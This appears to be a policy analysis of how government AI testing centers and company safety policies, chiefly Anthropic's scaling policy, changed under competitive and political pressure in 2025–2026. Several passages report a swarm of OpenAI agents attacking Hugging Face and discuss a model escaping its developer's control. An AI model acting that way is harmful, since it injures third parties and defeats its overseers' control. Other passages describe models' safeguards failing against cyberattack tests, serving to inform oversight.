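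Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its stated mission in 2026 still concerns the risks of advanced AI. But in a speech where he called the danger catastrophic, he assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". This limits the institute's influence on decisions, because a bad result would not by itself stop a release.

Lutnick was more hostile when he renamed the American institute in June 2025. "For far too long", he said in the Commerce Department's announcement, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This misdescribed the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone, and Lutnick kept most of its testing. Carvao (2025) argued a month later that the new name was more than an administrative change, since "language is never neutral"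 in AI governance. The renamed center was also to be industry's main point of contact in Washington, but neither the name nor the new role shows whether the testers then worked differently.

### Trump in 2026

By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for more government oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Altman agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that the president responded on September 14 by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that only China was happy about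 the campaign against AI.

In RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), Trump also compares the warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that he listed them alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and that his adviser David Sacks had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. These statements reflect partisan conflict as much as the framing of AI as a race, and the two are hard to separate when the same posts contain both.

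Trump's argument about the companies also contradicted Vance's. In Paris, Vance had suspected large companies of wanting regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulation can't easily protect the leading companies and also bankrupt them. The administration used both arguments against regulation, which suggests that it had settled on its position before choosing its reasons.

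His actions did not match the posts either. In the same series he claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and his government had already temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models. Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, he signed the voluntary safety accord with six AI companies.

In early November, the CBS program "60 Minutes" asked Trump whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. "I don't mind guardrails", he replied, according to the Reuters story *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), and he was open to working on them with Democrats. But he didn't want rules to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. China does regulate AI, and since 2023 has required companies to register many public chatbots with the authorities.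 On November 19, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump's tone softened in November, but the amount of regulation he would accept did not clearly change. Electoral politics may explain the softer tone, since ABC News had described AI as a political liability in September. He made the comparison with China both when he rejected guardrails and when he accepted them, so it was more constant than his view of the risk.

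### How words could weaken safety work

Speeches like these could weaken a safety function through its budget, because officials who draft spending requests may ask for less money for work that the vice president has ridiculed. The reported plan to dismiss NIST staff came in the same month as the Paris speech, but it also threatened the chip-subsidy staff, even though Vance had just said that chip factories would win the AI future. Britain's institute gained a new team on criminal misuse the same day it dropped "safety" from its name. A memo citing the administration's view of safety as the reason for a cut would be much better evidence than the dates.

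Hostile speeches may also deter recruits. A researcher with an offer from an AI company has little reason to join a government office when the president calls part of its subject a hoax. In the best-documented case, however, the Commerce Department reversed its choice of Collin Burns. Mitchell reports that Burns was already in the onboarding process when the department chose Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term, so the Paris speech fourteen months earlier had not deterred Burns. The reversal may well have discouraged other researchers, but showing that would take data on applications or on people's stated reasons for turning down jobs. It also came before the "hoax" posts, so it isn't evidence of their effect.

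The third possibility is that criticism for loosening a safety pledge hurts a company's reputation less when the government is also dismissing the risk. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment a year after Vance's speech, but its main argument was about rivals, and it could have made that argument under any president. The evidence would be stronger if a company cited the government's attitude when it weakened a policy, or kept stricter promises in Europe than in America.

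The events of September 2026 suggest that official hostility does not necessarily stop companies from talking about safety. Altman had opposed further European regulation in Paris, yet he called for a slower pace when the White House was at its most dismissive. Microsoft published a code of conduct on human control of AI on the same day as Trump's posts. But asking for rules that would bind every company is much easier than keeping a promise that rivals have not made, so an executive can publicly call for such rules while quietly abandoning the promise.

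## Agency records: money, staff, leadership and publication at the US testing center

Budgets, appointments and orders are better evidence of how a testing office is faring than speeches are. At NIST's AI testing center, the staff cuts of 2025 seem to have done less damage than the press predicted. More changed in 2026, when the center lost two directors in three months, the White House gave an important new testing job to other agencies, and officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The clearest sign of competition is a less conspicuous cut in the time the government gets with a new model before its developer shares it more widely.

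### Planned and actual dismissals

In February 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers, more than half of the staff working on subsidies for American chip factories, and two-thirds of those working on chip research. Axios called the AI Safety Institute, as the center was then named, "gutted", and Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for", although the cuts were still only planned. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notices but officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss.

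On March 3 the Commerce Department dismissed 73 people, about 15% of the planned number. According to Axios (2025), 42 of the 73 worked in the chip offices, and none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same two totals. At most 31 of those dismissed could have come from the AI institute, and if Axios is right, none of them tested models. Neither outlet gives a number for the institute, which had lost its director in early February, before any of the dismissals.

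Another round of layoffs came during the government shutdown of October 2025. The Commerce Department laid off about 600 people by the White House budget office's count, or about 440 by its own. Fewer than 40 were at NIST, according to Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan*. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs. The NIST employees worked on the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps manufacturers with technology, and the Baldrige program, which helps businesses stay competitive. The president had proposed eliminating both programs in his budget request.

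Neither round looks like an attempt to speed up AI by getting rid of testers. The head of a manufacturers' association complained that the October layoffs would make it harder to compete with China.

### Seven hundred departures

NIST has lost far more staff through resignations and similar measures than through dismissals. In early 2026 Kevin Stine, who runs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board that the agency had shed more than 700 positions this way since Trump took office. That is about a fifth of the roughly 3,400 people NIST had employed, and nearly ten times the number dismissed in March. Stine's own laboratory had lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

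CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) describes how the cuts affected a program that checks whether commercial encryption products are good enough for federal use. Its last 30 checks had taken an average of 348 days. Its backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but David Hawes, the program's manager, said this progress was "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be in much better shape if they had stayed. Anyone who saw only the shrinking backlog would have thought the program was getting stronger.

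The figure of 89 does not cover the AI center, which NIST (2026) lists separately from the laboratory in a March presentation. Stine said that critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would still get adequate resources, so the race with China may even have protected AI work inside a shrinking agency. The center, CAISI, has also tried to grow by inviting AI experts to express interest in federal jobs and guest research posts. But ABC News reported in November 2026 that people had been leaving. Without earlier and current headcounts, an outsider can't tell whether the center has more or fewer testers than it did in January 2025.

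### Ten million dollars a year

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. In November, a month into fiscal 2027, ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart.

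The rest of NIST was short of money too. A spending package before Congress in early 2026 would have cut $13 million from the agency's laboratories, more than the center's whole appropriation. Stine called these "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

A small budget is weak evidence that competitive pressure weakened the center. Roll Call and Transformer report what Congress provided and considered but not what the White House requested, so they don't establish whether the administration wanted to underfund it. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so not all the competing companies wanted a weaker tester.

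That sum could double under a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which the House Science Committee voted for unanimously on June 25, 2026. The bill would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the center would have to do. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he too supported a higher figure. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

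Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a procedural rule that stops such a bill from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The center's legal basis may matter more than its money. The executive branch gave the center its responsibilities, so a hostile administration could remove them without asking Congress. The bill would make that harder and would also order a study of moving the center out of NIST. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers had considered housing it in the Energy, War or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

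### Two directors in three months

Accounts differ on how Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April 2026. The Washington Post reported that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) repeats this account, which relies on anonymous sources. According to the Commerce Department, as cited in Mitchell, Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall.

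These accounts are partly compatible, since someone in his first week can be at work and still in onboarding. They conflict over who made the decision, and the department gives no reason for it. The Post's explanation fits the timing, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, during a dispute over military use of the company's models. Neither account suggests that officials removed Burns because they expected him to slow the industry down.

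Fall resigned in July, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. But in its April statement to Mitchell, the department called Fall the center's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites public reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. Axios and MeriTalk both report that Fall resigned, and neither gives his reasons.

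Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, also took over as the center's acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the center still didn't have one by November 8. Routine testing can continue under a part-time head, but an acting director who also runs NIST is probably less able to defend an unwelcome finding against the White House.

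### From 90 days to 30

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. It can help defenders repair those flaws or attackers exploit them. The White House responded with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

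The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the main work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must consult several parties, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they share it with other trusted partners.

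A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days. Trump called off its signing on May 21, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that Trump had raised concerns about stifling innovation, and that David Sacks, who had left as White House AI adviser in March, dropped his opposition once the window shrank to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

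This decision has more direct evidence of race framing behind it than any other decision about government testing in this period. The president cited the US lead in AI as his reason for stopping the draft order, and the maximum testing time then fell by two-thirds. But his remark was about the draft as a whole, and the signed order still promised more testing time than some in the industry wanted. Competition seems to have limited a new safety function here more than it weakened an existing one.

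Another argument for the shorter window is unrelated to China. The partners who receive a model after the government are supposed to use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids. If the government keeps the model for 90 days, those partners could have to wait that long to start looking for security flaws in their own systems.

The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, and the center completed a full assessment on July 8, according to CAISI (2026). That took at most 22 days, so a similar assessment would fit into the 30-day window with about a week to spare. That may not leave enough time for repairs. The Brennan Center points out that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is, and that fixes take time even when they agree. Since the program is voluntary, a developer could apparently release the model after 30 days regardless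 of what the testers found.

The choice of agencies makes more sense in principle than in practice. The testing center's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so it made sense to give classified ones to the NSA. But CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, 70 times the testing center's appropriation. The Brennan Center also doubts that the Treasury, which knows bank security well, has the expertise to lead on AI risks in general. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the testing center was already doing. The signed order gave the testing center's parent department a slightly better position than the May draft, which had left the commerce secretary out of the consultations.

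### Which reports stopped

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The center could still test models and work with other agencies. The May press release quoted by Fortune (2026) had put the center's completed evaluations at more than 40 and announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

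The instruction came amid concern that people could use models like Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason for secrecy, because a report on which attacks a model can carry out and where its safeguards fail helps defenders prepare but can also help attackers choose a model.

The halt was narrower than some coverage suggests. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of the center's news includes assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) published after the halt. The list also includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to its users' abilities.

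The center and its British counterpart published a quite detailed report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the model's release. The testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in software that Google's Chrome browser uses. Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on the target with any of them, but the leading models did so with about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

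They did not name the leading American models in the text. The GLM-5.2 assessment does name two American models, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and Opus 4.6 from February 2026, but both were several months old. The public could therefore read about the dangers of a new Chinese model by name, but not those of the newest American models.

Secrecy can explain this difference. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, was about to let anyone download the model, so attackers would soon have learned what it could do. They may know less about an American model whose developer limits access. Competition can also explain the difference, because a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses helps American companies sell their own models, while a report on an American model's dangers does not.

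The difference may also predate the halt. In earlier entries on NIST's list, the models that the renamed center evaluated by name came from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. If the center was already publishing little about American models, the public lost less information from the halt than one might infer from the number of completed evaluations.

Two members of Congress objected to different parts of the policy. In a letter of June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to allow the center to publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and that the center had publicly exposed security problems in DeepSeek's models. His office's press release, *Budd Calls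 for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge, which shows that race framing can support openness as well as speed.

Khanna's August letter cited reports that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had directed the center to study. Officials who cared only about making Chinese AI look bad would have had strong reason to include these subjects, so the omission counts against the race with China as the explanation for what the center publishes.

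### A hidden framework and an informal chain of command

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework around the order's 60-day deadline, but was still withholding it when CBS News reported on it in September. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records. Cairncross's office still refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information.

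The framework's test questions, and perhaps its thresholds, should probably stay secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks American testers can't detect. But the government could publish the list of companies taking part, the name of the agency in charge and the consequences of a bad result without helping an attacker.

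The informal reporting line to the White House that emerged in November is even harder to assess. Two former officials described it anonymously to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried. The story does not name the White House office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Because the arrangement is informal, there may also be no order or memo for Congress to request.

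The arrangement could plausibly bring the center more prominence and money, as hoped, because the center had little say in the administration's main AI decisions during the summer. The former officials' account doesn't establish whether White House staff can change the findings or only receive them, or whether the center can still send a bad result to other agencies if the White House objects, so it isn't enough to judge the critics' fear of interference.

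### The center on the four tests

The center has a mandate, but no law protects it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) found that the center kept testing after Trump returned to office, although people had expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI. Its emphasis did change. Three of its five focus areas in the March 2026 presentation are supporting AI adoption in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. The other two are deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The center can still test for dangerous capabilities, but it must divide its limited staff between that work and helping American AI compete.

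The center's capacity is small, but its two assessments of Chinese models within about a month of each other suggest a competent team. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. In May the Commerce Department removed the web page describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. The agreements may still be in force, but the removal makes them harder to check.

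The center's independence has clearly weakened. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed a director because of his former employer. Officials then told the center what it could not publish, and they may now see its findings before other people do. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but the halt on publication would make such a change difficult to detect.

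The center is weakest in its influence on government decisions. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the public. It apparently acted after another company warned of a loophole in the models' safeguards. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days earlier, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The center also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

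The episode shows that the government could restrict a powerful model within days, despite its preference for light regulation. It had no procedure linking such a decision to the center's tests. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic afterward, but it was Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access.

The center may still have an effect in private by telling developers about flaws that they fix before release. Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to the center in the documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which listed several from the British institute. This is weak evidence that the center has little effect, since a developer might leave out findings that the government wants to keep secret.

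### Sorting the causes

The table gives the likeliest cause of each change. Several have more than one.

| Change | Likeliest cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals and departures at NIST | General cuts | Chip, manufacturing and encryption staff also lost jobs or colleagues |
| Budget of about $10 million | Unclear | Spending limits in Congress; no known White House request |
| Removal of Burns | Partisan conflict | Anonymous officials cited his work at Anthropic |
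| Testing window cut from 90 to 30 days | Racing | Trump's remark about the lead; his worry about innovation |
| Classified tests assigned to other agencies | Secrecy | The center's mandate covers unclassified work |
| Halt on publishing model reports | Secrecy | Concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Resignation of Fall | Unknown | The department says the post was temporary |
| Framework withheld | Probably secrecy | The testing process is classified, but no full explanation is public |
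| Informal reporting to the White House | Unclear | Two anonymous former officials |

Rivalry between officials may explain some of these changes better than any of the four causes. In June, Axios described a clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross wasn't moving urgently enough. Both men gained from the June order, according to the Wall Street Journal, while the center became one voice among many. A White House office wants the center to report to it, perhaps simply to win this contest. Such rivalry would weaken the center's independence even without competition from China in AI.

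"Partisan conflict" is also an imprecise description of what happened to Burns. The administration's dispute was with one company over military contracts, and some of the center's strongest supporters in Congress are Republicans. The committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill.

Most of the table is easier to interpret if we ask what the government would have done without rivals. It would probably have cut NIST's staff anyway, since it was cutting staff across the government, and it would still have been fighting with Anthropic. It would have had less reason to reject the 90-day draft. The publication halt is harder to judge, because rivalry gives officials a reason for secrecy as well as for speed. They would have wanted to keep dangerous details from criminals in any case, but they also want to keep them from foreign governments, including China's.

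Internal records could settle some of this. Emails from May might show whether Trump's advisers objected to 90 days because of China, because of lobbying or because infrastructure operators needed the models sooner. The most useful record of the center's own work would be a list of the problems it reported to developers before each release, what the developers did about them and how long they took.

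## Company policies compared across versions

Companies publish their safety policies and usually explain the changes, so outsiders can compare the versions. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added wording that ties their caution to what rivals do. The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Many other edits had no stated connection to rivals, and some made the policies stricter.

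### Anthropic's original promise

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would, for example, make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were in place.

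The promise was meant to change behavior inside the company. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls developing the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One goal was to create "forcing functions," meaning that a company that has called a model unsafe to train without certain protections has a strong reason to build them in time. This seems to have worked at least once. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

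Version 1.0 had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", which plainly didn't cover a competitor having a better product. Anthropic's example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In such an emergency, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

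The pause commitment was also vague about the most dangerous models. Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and a pledge to wait for safeguards means little until someone specifies them. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. In March 2025, with version 2.1, it dropped that promise, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups. The higher levels were still largely undefined when it gave up the pause commitment a year later.

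### A wider exception and a narrower security standard

Anthropic kept the pause commitment in version 2.0 (October 2024) but widened the exception in a footnote. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

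Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* widened an exception written for something like a rogue state, so that a careless competitor could also trigger it. Anthropic made this change three months before Trump returned to office, so the new administration's policies can't explain it. The changelog in version 3.4 (2026) describes eleven notable changes made in version 2.0, but the wider exception isn't among them.

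Most of the changes it does describe came from experience. Anthropic had promised to test its models at least every three months, but extended this to six because teams under the shorter deadline had favored frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy updates page that it broke the letter of the old rules. Its latest tests finished three days late, and some left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

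A longer interval is a sensible way to prevent rushed tests. But a company without rivals could also have kept the three-month rule and slowed its development to allow time for better tests, so competition may have contributed to this change too, although Anthropic didn't mention it.

The May 2025 change to the ASL-3 security standard is harder to judge. The standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, effective May 14, excluded every sophisticated insider. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

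Anthropic's explanation was that, at this level, it feared large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards to get help with weapons, and the few employees able to steal the model hardly affected that risk. This may well be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic may have found it couldn't meet the old standard by the release date. An internal assessment from that spring of its defenses against insiders would show whether it could.

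### What Anthropic dropped, moved and kept in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this pledge with two lists: the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever other companies do, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

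Anthropic's policy now lists the strongest security measures among its recommendations. RAND, a research organization, grades the protection of model weights from Security Level 1 to 5. Level 4 should stop most operations by the world's leading state hackers, and Level 5 should stop even their top-priority ones. Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 for any developer whose model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own AI development.

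Anthropic argued that one company can't meet the highest security standards alone, quoting RAND's view that Level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. But Anthropic recommends Level 4, and the quotation doesn't show that a company willing to pay for that level and accept the delay couldn't reach it.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, access controls and rewards for finding ways around them. It promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever its rivals do. In this respect, version 3.0 is stricter than the version it replaced, whose exception would have let Anthropic lower its required safeguards in response to a careless rival.

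It also added two kinds of document. The first, the Risk Report, is published every three to six months and must assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic may base its case on marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to the risk rivals' models already create. If that argument is important to a decision to proceed, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. In that case, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. In other cases, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

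The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic hopes that publishing them will protect work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Company policies rarely acknowledge competitive pressure this directly. In an encouraging early result, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). However, Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, and it could have removed the goal without breaking a promise.

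On the four tests, the new policy gives safety staff a clear mandate and probably improves the information that reaches the board, but it weakens the effect of a bad finding. A missing safeguard was supposed to stop the model under the old rule, whereas the new rule instead requires Anthropic to explain publicly why it is going ahead.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix covers three situations in which competitors' behavior determines what Anthropic promises. The last row of this table describes the case the appendix leaves out.

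| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
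| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Most people who worry about an AI race have the last row in mind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but doesn't promise to pause.

The two promises to delay also apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable. A model meets this definition if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not trigger either promise unless it also met this definition.

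Anthropic promises full caution only while it believes it has "a significant lead", so its rule for a clear lead resembles the leading team's strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Uncertainty further weakens the promises. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, but companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a competitor will soon have one.

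### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for these changes is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also be less able to influence policy and could no longer do research on the most advanced models. On this view, a pause could make the world more dangerous.

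Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost. It gave up the pause commitment because it expected competitive pressure to become severe, before it had to choose publicly between honoring the commitment and keeping pace with competitors.

Anthropic gave two other reasons. Its tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by the whole industry. It also cited "an anti-regulatory political climate" in which policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. This statement is better evidence than the dates of speeches that official attitudes affect company policy, because the company made the connection itself. However, Anthropic didn't single out the Trump administration's rhetoric, and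 could also have been thinking of Congress.

If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer stops, the risk falls only to 7.8%, so each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the risk in place. If all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 9.6%.

The collective action argument justifies continuing only if the careful developer makes its rivals safer by staying in the race. In this example, it would have to cut each rival's risk from 2% to about 1.5%, or the world would be safer if it dropped out.

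Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible companies lead others to improve. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. But Amodei also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", which pushes in the opposite direction. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

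The marginal risk argument works better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist looking for help with a weapon can use the least protected model, so one company's restraint may achieve little if similar models are freely available. But if a company's own model escapes its control, a rival's carelessness doesn't make the escape less harmful. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards that mattered were OpenAI's. Marginal risk is therefore a poor reason for a company to relax control of its own systems.

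### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics reply that a promise matters only when it is hard to keep. Anthropic had strong rivals in September 2023 and could foresee that it might lose customers and influence if it paused, yet it allowed an exception only for extreme emergencies. If it can withdraw the pledge as soon as those losses look serious, outsiders were wrong to rely on it and have little reason to rely on the replacements.

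Anthropic also benefited from the promise while it lasted. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of the company's reputation for responsible practices, and the pause commitment was among the best known of these. Some of them might have gone elsewhere if the company had said in 2023 that it would pause only when its rivals were careful or far behind.

Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a "living document" and published its changes and reasons. That is a good defense against a charge of deception, but the objection still holds, because a policy that the company reserves the right to change is not a fixed commitment.

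Still, the promise helped produce the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic has kept, so the critics go too far if they conclude that it did nothing. A revocable promise can change behavior for as long as breaking it would be embarrassing, which in this case was about two and a half years.

Anthropic's later lobbying is some evidence that it believes the collective action argument and wasn't only using it as an excuse. A company that won't slow down alone for that reason should want a law that slows everyone, and in November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves and control the pace of all frontier development. Supporting such a law is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic would pause if its rivals did.

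### Did the old rules discourage honest findings?

Another argument for dropping the pause commitment is that the prospect of a costly pause gives a company a reason not to admit that a model is dangerous. The temptation is strongest when the evidence is unclear, as it was for biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

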